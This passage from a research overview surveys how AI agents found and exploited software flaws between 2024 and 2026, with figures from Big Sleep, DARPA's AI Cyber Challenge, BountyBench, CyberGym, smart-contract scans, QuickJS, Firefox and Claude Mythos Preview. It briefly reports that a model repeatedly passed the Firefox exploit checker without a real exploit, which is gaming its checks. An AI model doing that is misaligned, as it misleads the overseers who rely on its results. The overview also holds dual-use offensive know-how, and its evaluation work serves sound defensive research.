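By the end of October 2026, Big Sleep's public tracker listed 87 reports, of which maintainers had fixed 82 (94%), according to Lbath and colleagues. Maintainers rarely fix flaws that don't exist, so nearly all the reports probably described real ones. Maintainers fixed a similar share, 93%, of 376 reports from Project Zero between 2019 and 2021, before the team used language models. Big Sleep's 94% covers only the reports that Google chose to send, not everything the agent flagged.

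### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested the same ability on a larger scale. Unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge, it used real open-source projects written in C and Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark and the file-transfer tool curl. The organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the language models could not have already memorised the answers.

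Seven teams out of 42 reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm whose system came second, describes a strict ban on human interaction. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems had no internet access beyond approved models and the resources needed to build them. This prevented them from looking up answers, which was a serious worry with the 2024 tests.

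DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). The 86% is a combined score, so each system may have found far fewer flaws on its own. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and fixed 25%, or 22 found and 15 fixed according to DARPA (2024).

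The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025. Using the final's database and the teams' code, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 25 in ten projects. Every team found at least one. DARPA then offered bonus prizes for using the systems on important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

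#### How the systems combined fuzzers with models

Five of the seven teams ran two kinds of search side by side. In one, a model assisted a fuzzer, which searches for flaws by altering sample inputs. The model read the code and wrote short Python scripts that generated samples in the right format. When the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, the model could try to write an input that would.

In the other kind of search, an agent tried to trigger a suspected flaw directly. Most of these systems first used models and static analysers to list suspicious places in the code. Three teams then each used one agent to get the program to reach the suspicious line and another to make it fail there.

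The two searches also exchanged results. When an agent's input almost worked, it went to the fuzzer, which might cause a crash by changing it slightly. Some fuzzers also passed on inputs that had reached a suspicious line without triggering the flaw, so that an agent could try to trigger it.

The three leading teams used models differently. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, ran many independent tools that shared their inputs, and it was the only system to add concolic execution. Trail of Bits' Buttercup followed fixed procedures and called on mid-priced models only where ordinary tools fell short. RoboDuck, built by the company Theori, came third and left most decisions to agents.

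Atlantis scored 393 points, Buttercup 219 and RoboDuck 211. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, so the scores are weak evidence of which design was best. Buttercup and RoboDuck largely stopped scoring partway through the competition, most likely because Wireshark's compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space.

To see how much the models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. The fuzzers found 34, so more than half the flaws did not need a language model. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs had to follow stricter rules. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 that the fuzzers missed. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system had been shown a recent code change that contained the flaw, much as Big Sleep had started from a change. Others lay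 behind steps such as decompression or text decoding, which usually defeat a fuzzer's random changes to inputs.

Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of these 22, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. They did not rerun the systems with the models switched off, which would have been a more direct test. Still, three teams had little beyond basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found flaws that the fuzzers alone had missed.

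#### Where automatic checks failed

Even memory errors sometimes caused problems for the automatic checks. One planted flaw in a video decoder showed up only with a different sanitizer, and only Buttercup handled it correctly. Another crashed its program on the second run but not the first. The organisers had run each input 100 times, but systems that tested each input only once discarded correct answers.

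Checking fixes was harder, because a sanitizer can confirm that a fix stops the crash but not that the fix is correct. Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write fixes for the planted flaws. Experts reviewed the 53 fixes that passed every automatic test and found 20 of them faulty. Some hid the symptom without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover.

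#### What a find cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, which could be a crashing input, a fix, a verdict on someone else's report or a bundle of these. It is not the cost per flaw, because several teams could succeed on the same flaw, and one system submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw before it stopped working.

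The teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws (54 planted and 18 real), including the work on fixes. One good system working alone would presumably have cost less, because seven teams were paying to search the same code.

### Checking flaws that cause no crash

Flaws in phone apps are harder to check automatically because many are logic errors. *Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) proposes having a model write a new check for each suspected flaw. One agent plans how to demonstrate the flaw, a second carries out the plan on an emulated phone, and a third decides whether it worked. The third agent always inspects the phone itself instead of relying on the second agent's report. To confirm that a screen opens without a login, for example, it checks which screen is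 open and whether anyone is logged in.

This separation caught a fair number of mistakes. On a benchmark of 60 deliberately flawed apps, the checking agent rejected 12.6% of the successes that the acting agent claimed. When both ran on a stronger model, it rejected 4.7%. But the check relies on a model's judgement, so it can be fooled in ways that a sanitizer cannot.

Wang and Zhou then ran the system on 169 real apps, all under 5 megabytes so that their code would fit into the model's working memory. It flagged 136 possible flaws, then rejected 29 of them in its own check. Wang and Zhou reviewed the remaining 107 by hand and judged 104 to be real, which gives the study's figure of 97%. Before the system's check, the figure was 76% (104 of 136).

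The system produced a working proof of concept for 57 of the 104 real flaws. It also wrongly confirmed three flaws that were not real. All 47 findings that it neither proved nor rejected were real, so the gain in precision came from rejecting bad candidates, not from the proofs. Results depended heavily on the type of flaw. The system demonstrated 12 of 15 code-injection flaws but only 1 of 23 in network communication, because the emulator could not intercept network traffic.

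### How many reports were real

Precision, the share of an agent's reports that describe real flaws, determines how much work the agent makes for other people. A maintainer reads an average of 20 reports to find one real flaw at 5% precision, and about 1.4 at 72%.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 functions, flags 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. If 50 functions are flawed, it reports 40 real flaws and 19 false alarms, for a precision of 68%. In well-tested software with only two flawed functions, the same agent would report 1.6 real flaws on average and about 20 false alarms, for a precision of 7%. A check that removed 95% of those false alarms would raise precision to 62%. Automatic checks are therefore most valuable in software that experts have already searched, where the remaining flaws are rare.

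The best-known precision figures from 2025 are hard to compare because each leaves out something different. *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads code without running it. The agent picks a value that could cause a bug, such as a null pointer, and asks a language model to trace it one function at a time, through at most four functions. A validator then looks for contradictions, such as a path that needs the same condition to be both true and false. In a first test on 15 projects, the agent found 40 real bugs and raised 11 false alarms, at an average cost of $2.54 per project. Without the validator, it raised more than three times as many false alarms.

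In a larger scan, the agent found 185 new bugs, and developers confirmed or fixed 174 of them, or 94%. The 185 exclude about 30 reports that the researchers judged to be false alarms. With those included, about 86% of the agent's reports were real bugs by the researchers' judgement, and developers confirmed or fixed about 80%. Lbath and colleagues use the 94% figure to date the first expert-quality discovery by an agent to May 2025, but 80% would fall short of their threshold of about nine in ten. More than four fifths of the bugs came from two projects, libuv and memcached.

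XBOW's figure came from a tougher setting. XBOW is a commercial agent that tests applications, and its developers submitted its findings to companies through HackerOne, a platform where organisations pay outsiders for reports of flaws. By June 2025 the companies had closed 886 of the reports and judged 72% of those genuine. The companies owned the software and had no reason to favour XBOW, although the published count comes from XBOW itself.

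XBOW had sent 1,060 reports. About 60% of them were genuine if every report still open is counted as false, and about 77% if every one is counted as genuine. Lbath and colleagues treat XBOW's work as the first time an agent found flaws in real software at level A4, meaning without human help on a given target. If they leave out results that only a developer vouches for, the date of the first case moves from June to August 2025, the month of the Android study.

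The share of flaws that these systems missed is unknown, as it is for any search of real software, and tests with known flaws give only a rough indication. The AI Cyber Challenge systems together missed 14% of the planted flaws, and Wang and Zhou's system missed 13 of the 60 labelled flaws in its benchmark. Ordinary fuzzing found more than half of the planted flaws, and real ones may be much harder to find. An agent can also raise its precision by reporting only the easiest cases, and readers could not tell this from the precision figure.

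### False reports at curl

Many people who used language models to look for flaws in 2025 did not use a validator. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, complained about AI-written reports, most of which he found invalid. Only about 5% of the reports curl received that year proved to be real, according to figures collected by Lbath and colleagues. In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws.

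By October 2026 he was describing a high volume of high-quality reports. Most of the flaws were of low or medium severity, but they were real. This is one maintainer's experience with one heavily tested program, and it doesn't separate the effects of better models and more careful senders. XBOW's 72% in mid-2025 suggests that checking already made a large difference with the models of the time, though curl probably had far fewer flaws left to find than the applications XBOW tested.

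### Crashes without attacks

Most of these discoveries fell well short of a working attack. Big Sleep's input made SQLite stop at an internal check that exists only in test versions. The human researchers worked out that, in a released version, the same mistake would corrupt a pointer and could probably be exploited, but they did not report building an exploit. RepoAudit never ran the code, and nearly everything it found was a misused empty pointer or a memory leak. Such bugs usually crash a program or slow it down and seldom give an attacker control.

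In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams earned up to two points for an input that crashed a program and up to six for a fix. They earned nothing extra for an exploit that took control of the program, so they had no reason to build one. The final therefore doesn't show that their systems were unable to do so.

The gap is narrower for logic errors. An agent that proves a flaw by opening another patient's record has already done what an attacker would want. Some of the 57 demonstrations in the Android study were close to attacks in this sense, but they ran on an emulated phone that the researchers controlled. Another 47 of the real flaws had no demonstration.

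Well into 2026, agents in some settings were still worse at proving flaws than at finding them. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested agents on Windows components without their source code. General-purpose agents came close to specialised ones at finding flaws, but struggled to produce inputs that demonstrated the flaws under a debugger. They became competitive once they had better tools for exploring and debugging compiled programs. The project found 39 zero-days and earned $203,000 in bounties, and it still measured success by proof of concept.

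## 2025 to March 2026: the first tests of finding and exploiting together

Most agents that found new flaws in 2024 and 2025 stopped once they had made the program crash, and most agents that wrote exploits started from someone else's description of the flaw. In May 2025, researchers began to test both abilities on the same software. These tests could show which ability limited agents more, and by March 2026 the limit seemed to have shifted from one to the other.

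### Bug bounties as a price list

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Eight agents got up to three attempts at each of three tasks. For Exploit, the agent received the full bug report and had to write an exploit that achieved a set goal. For Patch, it received details of the flaw and had to fix the code. For Detect, it received only the code and a running copy of the system, and had to find a flaw and write an exploit for it.

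The best scores were 5 of the 40 flaws on Detect (12.5%), 27 on Exploit (67.5%) and 36 on Patch (90%). The five detections were worth $3,720 in bounties, and the most valuable set of patches was worth $14,422. Exploit has no dollar figure because bounty programmes pay for reports and fixes.

Detect is really the combined task, since finding a flaw without exploiting it scored nothing. The product formula gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty came from finding. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the model o3, had the best Detect score. With the bug report in hand, it exploited 47.5% of the flaws. If it exploited the flaws it found for itself at the same rate, it must have found about 26% of them:

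$$0.26 \times 0.475 \approx 0.125$$

The true share could be lower, because an agent probably finds the easier flaws first and exploits more of those. It could also be higher, because the grader usually gave no credit for a real flaw that was missing from its list. In either case, agents were probably worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

The grader could also handle logic errors, which a sanitizer cannot detect. One such error, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let any logged-in customer delete another customer's project. The researchers ran each exploit on the flawed version and on a version with the flaw fixed. An exploit that worked only on the flawed version must have depended on that flaw. This method needs a fix to compare against, so it can't confirm a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

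When the researchers told the agents only the general class of flaw, the eight agents' combined Detect earnings rose from $9,700 to $18,705, counting a bounty again for every agent that earned it. The standard list has fewer than 1,000 classes, so Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent without this hint could try them all. Doing so would take much more computing.

Patching scored highest partly because the agent knew what to fix, and the fix was often short. The fix for Lunary needed one extra condition in a database command. But the grader checked only that the known exploit failed and that the existing tests still passed. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, experts had rejected 20 of 53 fixes that passed every automatic test, so the 90% patching score is probably too high. The scaffold also made a large difference. o3 patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex but 35% when run in the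 researchers' simpler agent, while its Exploit scores were much closer, at 47.5% and 37.5%.

### Reproducing 1,507 old flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a far larger set of known flaws, 1,507 from 188 projects, all drawn from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The agent received a short description of a flaw and the code from before the fix. To pass, it needed only a proof of concept, an input that crashed the old version but not the fixed one.

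Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws. On a sample of 300, OpenAI's GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% when it reasoned at length and 7.7% when it reasoned as little as possible. Agents struggled with complicated file formats. They succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known crashing input was longer than 100 bytes, which was the case for about two thirds of the flaws.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws when given descriptions of them and 3.5% without. This relative drop was much smaller than the 2024 drop from 13 flaws to one, perhaps because the agent only had to cause a crash. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds. Each reproduced about the same number of flaws, but not all the same ones, so together they reproduced 18.4%, almost twice as many as the best scaffold alone.

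In some runs, agents found flaws that nobody had reported. In 759 cases, an agent's input also crashed the version that was supposed to be fixed. Of those inputs, 35 still crashed the newest version, and the researchers traced them to nine zero-days, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days. In another 18 cases, an old fix had been incomplete.

The researchers then let agents search the latest versions of 431 projects, containing 1,748 separate programs, without the descriptions. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which yielded 22 zero-days, or about one for every 80 programs. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days, four of which GPT-5 had also found. Together the models found 25 in the open search, which brought the total to 34. The model that was better at reproducing old flaws was also better at finding new ones. This is some evidence that the benchmark measures a useful skill, but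 it rests on only two models.

By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym's tasks, according to Anthropic. The successor benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers finding, proving and patching 920 flaws in 139 projects, but it also leaves out exploitation.

### A scan that just covered its costs

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts in simulation. The project was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency by fixed rules. The agent had to both find a flaw in a contract by itself and write an exploit that increased the agent's own balance.

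The researchers began with 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them. To rule out remembered answers, the researchers then counted only the 34 contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million, although two contracts accounted for 92% of the value. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 that were recent enough to test it.

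All of those contracts had flaws that somebody had already exploited, so the amounts taken are weak evidence of how much an attacker would profit. A real attacker also has to pay to search contracts without flaws. On October 3, 2025, the researchers therefore ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694, and the GPT-5 scan cost $3,476.

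If an attacker scans $N$ contracts at a cost of $c$ each, and a share $q$ of them yield exploits worth $R$ on average, then

$$\text{profit} = N(qR - c)$$

Here $N$ is 2,849, $q$ is 2 in 2,849, $R$ is $1,847 and $c$ is $1.22. The profit is $218, or $109 per exploit. The scan breaks even when $q = c/R$, or one success in about 1,514 contracts, and GPT-5 succeeded on about one in 1,425.

With only two successes, that margin could easily be luck. If successes occur at random, two are consistent with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 per scan. At $1,847 each, the expected takings could be anywhere from $450 to $13,000. The calculation also leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of laundering stolen money. So the study shows that an agent can find and exploit new flaws at a cost roughly equal to what they are worth, but not that such scans make money on average.

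Across four generations of Claude models, though, the median number of tokens (the units of text that models read and write) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If the cost of an entire scan fell by as much, the same two flaws would bring a profit of about $2,660. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the scan but would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was within reach. In the 405 older attacks, the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and complicated attacks did not bring in noticeably more.

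Smart contracts are unusually easy targets for a combined system. Their code is public, and an attacker can practise on an exact copy of the blockchain. The balance afterwards shows whether the exploit worked, so no expert has to judge it. A successful exploit also takes the money directly, whereas an attacker targeting the clinics would still have to deliver the exploit, move through the network and find something worth stealing. The simulation also gave the agents an advantage by starting each with a million units of the blockchain's currency, far more than most thieves could raise.

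A real attacker used one of the two new flaws four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000. One case proves little about the rate of rediscovery, but four days is much shorter than the years for which BUSBY's flaws typically stayed secret.

### More than 40 exploits for one new flaw

In January 2026, Sean Heelan tested language models on QuickJS, an interpreter that runs code written in JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. QuickJS is a smaller relative of a browser engine, and Heelan had described automatic exploits for web browsers as something of an open problem. An agent that Heelan had built on Opus 4.5 found a zero-day in QuickJS. Heelan then gave the flaw to separate agents running on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits.

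In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents using GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 write exploits for a flaw nobody else knew about, so they could not have copied a published exploit. Across six scenarios with different goals and combinations of modern defences, the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5, and most of the successes took less than an hour. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50. Including three other runs going at the same time, the cost was closer to $150.

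BUSBY's developers had typically needed weeks per exploit, but they worked on widely used commercial products and had to make their exploits reliable in the field. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan cautions that success on it doesn't prove the agents could exploit a browser. The agents used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit developers usually do, and found no new general way to defeat those defences.

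The experiment covered both finding and exploiting a flaw, but a person chose the target, passed the flaw from one agent to the next and set up the checks. The checks were simple because each exploit had to make QuickJS do something it normally cannot do. For example, an exploit meant to open a command shell passed if the shell responded.

Heelan concluded that the number of tokens a group can afford may soon limit its exploit development more than the number of hackers it employs. He was less sure about attacks inside a victim's network, where a wrong move can expose the attacker and end the operation. He urged AI companies to use billions of tokens attacking hard targets such as Firefox and to publish the results, even if the attempts produced no exploits.

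### Firefox: 22 vulnerabilities and two exploits

Anthropic published a smaller test of this kind on March 6, 2026. Over two weeks, its researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws, with help from the browser's developer, Mozilla. They first asked the model to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It did so surprisingly often, but it might have remembered some of them from its training data, so the researchers moved on to the current version.

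Opus 4.6 reported its first memory flaw after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had produced 50 more crashing inputs. It went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. These led to 22 CVE records, and Mozilla rated 14 of the flaws as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* describes the other 90 findings only as bugs.

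The precision of these reports depends on what counts as a success. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports were true positives, meaning real bugs, as one would expect when each includes a crash that a sanitizer can confirm. Only about 20% became vulnerabilities with CVE records. This low share isn't a sign of careless reporting, because Mozilla had asked for everything in bulk, including crashes that might have no bearing on security.

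*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, about 350 attempts to exploit dozens of the bugs. The model received the crashing inputs and hints about where to look. It attacked a cut-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. To succeed, it had to read one file on the test machine and write another, which the engine is designed to prevent. The researchers had to tighten the automatic checker several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

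Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, at a total cost of about $4,000. Neither exploit would have worked on an ordinary user's browser, because the test version lacked several defences, including the sandbox, which confines the damage when an attacker takes over part of the browser. A full attack would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox, so by the product formula its chance of success would have been lower still.

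Two successes in 350 attempts is a rate of about 0.6%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 520 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one exploit for any given bug. But Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that the bug they describe was easier to exploit than the others, and they can't fully explain why the model failed on the rest. The model might never have exploited some of those bugs however often it tried, and some may have been impossible for anyone to exploit.

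Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. It thought this gave defenders an advantage but doubted the gap would last very long.

### Why the weaker half changed

GPT-4 was worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them in 2024, and so were the agents later tested in BountyBench. But Opus 4.6 found dozens of real bugs in one of the world's best-tested programs and could exploit almost none of them. The models may have become better at finding than at exploiting, or the newer targets may have been harder to exploit.

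The targets differ in how much work remains after someone finds a flaw. Demonstrating a logic error is often already an attack. In a browser, a memory error usually causes only a crash, and an attacker needs several more steps to gain control of the program, each against defences designed to stop it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but among the Claude models only Opus 4.6 and its successors made any progress towards an exploit.

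Testing the same model on different targets is the best way to separate the two explanations. Opus 4.5 wrote exploits in four of Heelan's six QuickJS scenarios, but wrote none when Ben Asher and colleagues gave it the Firefox test. The tests had different goals and hints, but the model failed on the larger and more complex engine.

Smart contracts offer a second comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), published less than three weeks before the Firefox results, describes a benchmark of 117 contract flaws, most of them from open auditing competitions. Agents did best at exploiting, with GPT-5.3-Codex scoring 71.0%. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test with more models and got best scores of 61.1% for exploiting and 47.5% for finding. They then tested agents on 22 contracts that thieves had attacked after all the models came out. On these, the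 agents were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 exploit attempts by five agents made a profit.

That comparison has some weaknesses. The exploit tasks in EVMbench cover only 24 flaws, which its makers selected, so its two scores don't describe the same flaws. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, found that at least four flaws rated as high severity in the dataset couldn't be exploited in practice. The agents also had less help with the recent contracts, because they had to collect information from the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts, but it had a million units of currency, a tool for finding trades and up to eight tries. The result of zero in 110 therefore probably reflects the harder task as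 well as the harder contracts.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, provide a larger test of exploitation alone. It contains 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives a description and a working proof of concept, so someone else has already done the finding. With the main defences switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of the flaws within two hours each. Its results across these tests vary enormously:

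| Model | Target | Exploit result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | QuickJS, one new flaw | 4 of 6 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cut-down Firefox engine | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Contracts in EVMbench | 58.3% of points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 recently attacked contracts | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ExploitGym, defences off | 15 of 898 flaws |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut-down Firefox engine | 2 in about 350 attempts |

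Results also varied between models tested on the same target. In the Firefox test, five other Claude models wrote no exploits, Opus 4.6 wrote two, and Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced working exploits 181 times. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exploited 54 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Better models therefore overcame much of the weakness at exploiting hardened software within months.

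Some of the reversal also comes from how researchers scored the agents. In 2024, an agent had to find one particular flaw on each website. In Firefox, Opus 4.6 could report any flaw it found in nearly 6,000 files, and nobody knows how many it missed. The exploit test was stricter because the agent had to work with bugs from a fixed list. Finding might have looked much weaker if Anthropic could have measured the share of Firefox's flaws that the model found. EVMbench scores agents on the share of listed flaws they find, and even the best agent missed more than half.

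Harder targets are thus the better explanation for why models came to do worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them, since the same models did far better on easier targets. The rapid rise in CyberGym scores suggests that finding flaws became less of an obstacle because models improved. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would give one model both small websites and a browser as targets, with and without descriptions of the flaws, and score finding and exploiting separately.

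## April and May 2026: one model that finds flaws and exploits them

In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them and doubted that the gap would last. About a month later, on April 7, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that, according to Carlini and colleagues, could both find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and the researchers attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company released the model only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software.

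Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and in April outsiders could check little of it. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the company withheld the details of the rest. It published hashes for some of them instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document, so anyone who later sees the document can confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash is not evidence of what the document contains.

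### One agent per file

The search was simple. Each run used a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, that held a program and its source code. Inside it, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran on Mythos Preview with a short prompt asking it to look for a vulnerability. The agent worked much as Google's Naptime had, and finished with either a report and a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing.

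If a thousand agents started from the same place, many would find the same flaw, so the researchers had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then had each agent concentrate on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated files.

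A final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. For memory errors, a sanitizer had already confirmed that the flaw was real, so the agent mostly filtered out reports of flaws that would rarely matter. People then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

Mythos Preview reported many logic errors, including some that let a user log in without a password. These were harder to confirm because Carlini and colleagues had no near-perfect check for them. The model also searched programs whose source code is secret. It reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, then looked for flaws in both.

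### 181 exploits from a handful of bugs

Anthropic turned its March experiment on Firefox into a fixed test. Mythos Preview received crashing inputs that Opus 4.6 had found, sorted into 50 groups, and made five attempts from each group, for a total of 250. These figures come from the system card, the document on abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 attempts (72%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in about 350 attempts.

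Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, because although each attempt started from one group of crashes, the model could look through all the groups and choose which crashes to develop. When the researchers removed those two bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It exploited four different bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The success rate rose from under 1% to 72%, which probably matters more than the increase in usable bugs, since an attacker may need only one.

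Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, did better once the two best bugs were gone. The researchers suspect, based on a few logs, that it had recognised these two as the best candidates but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly when only those were left.

The target was again the cut-down Firefox without its sandbox, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself. Carlini and colleagues also describe a more complete browser attack, in which just visiting a web page would have let an attacker write to the core of the operating system. The model found and combined the first flaws on its own, but the researchers then worked with it to extend the attack, so this case is weaker evidence of what the model could do without people.

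### Seven thousand starting points

In the Firefox test, an earlier model had already found the flaws. In another Anthropic test, the model had to both find and exploit them. The researchers ran it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input, across about 1,000 open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. They graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control over which instructions the program executes next at tier 5.

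| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview crashed a little over twice as many targets as the older models. The difference was larger for the most severe result, full control of a program. Mythos Preview achieved this on ten fully patched programs, and the older models never did. If Opus 4.6 had been equally good at taking control, the chance that all ten successes went to Mythos Preview would have been about one in a thousand.

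Even so, most of the flaws that the model triggered in this test were far from a working attack, and only about 1.6% of its crashes became full takeovers. Mayhem, the pre-2018 system that scanned Debian programs, had turned about 1.8% of its bugs into exploits. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OSS-Fuzz had been testing the newer targets for years and each run in this test had only one try.

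### FreeBSD, after one request

The clearest public example of one agent both finding and exploiting a flaw involves the operating system FreeBSD. The researchers used their usual set-up but also asked for exploits, to tell which flaws were the most serious. After searching hundreds of files over several hours, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's network file-sharing code. Anyone on the internet could have used the exploit to take complete control of an affected server without logging in.

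Nobody helped between the request and the exploit, which would rate A4 on the autonomy scale. The flaw now has a public CVE record, so outsiders can at least confirm that the flaw was real. An independent company had gotten Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

Carlini and colleagues call this exploit relatively straightforward, because several defences that normally stop such a mistake from becoming an attack did not apply to this code. They add that someone reading the source might have assumed that the defences did apply and dismissed the flaw as harmless, but the attempt to exploit it showed that it could be used in an attack.

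The assessment also contains more striking stories that are harder to weigh. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. This one success does not show how many other attempts failed. Professional testers estimated that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks, which fits BUSBY's median of 22 days.

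### Linux, virtual machines and other failures

Mythos Preview also found many memory flaws in the Linux kernel, including some that an attacker could trigger over a network. It could not turn any of these into a remote exploit, even after several thousand scans. Linux has several layers of defence, and a single flaw typically allows only one forbidden action, such as reading or writing part of the kernel's memory, which is usually not enough for an exploit when those defences are on.

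The model did better when the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control of Linux from such an account. If a clinic runs its booking program on a Linux server, a remote kernel exploit could let a stranger take over the server directly. A stranger with only a local exploit like these would first need another way in, such as a flaw in the booking program.

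Mythos Preview also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets several cloud customers share one physical computer and keeps them apart. The flaw let a program inside one virtual machine write outside its permitted memory on the shared computer. This could easily crash the computer, and could conceivably form part of a larger attack. A working exploit would have been especially serious because it might have let one customer reach other customers' data.

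Outside testers also gave an early version of the model a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, and it found no new way to escape. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the widely used video library FFmpeg. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw, but the researchers think even a skilled attacker would struggle to exploit it.

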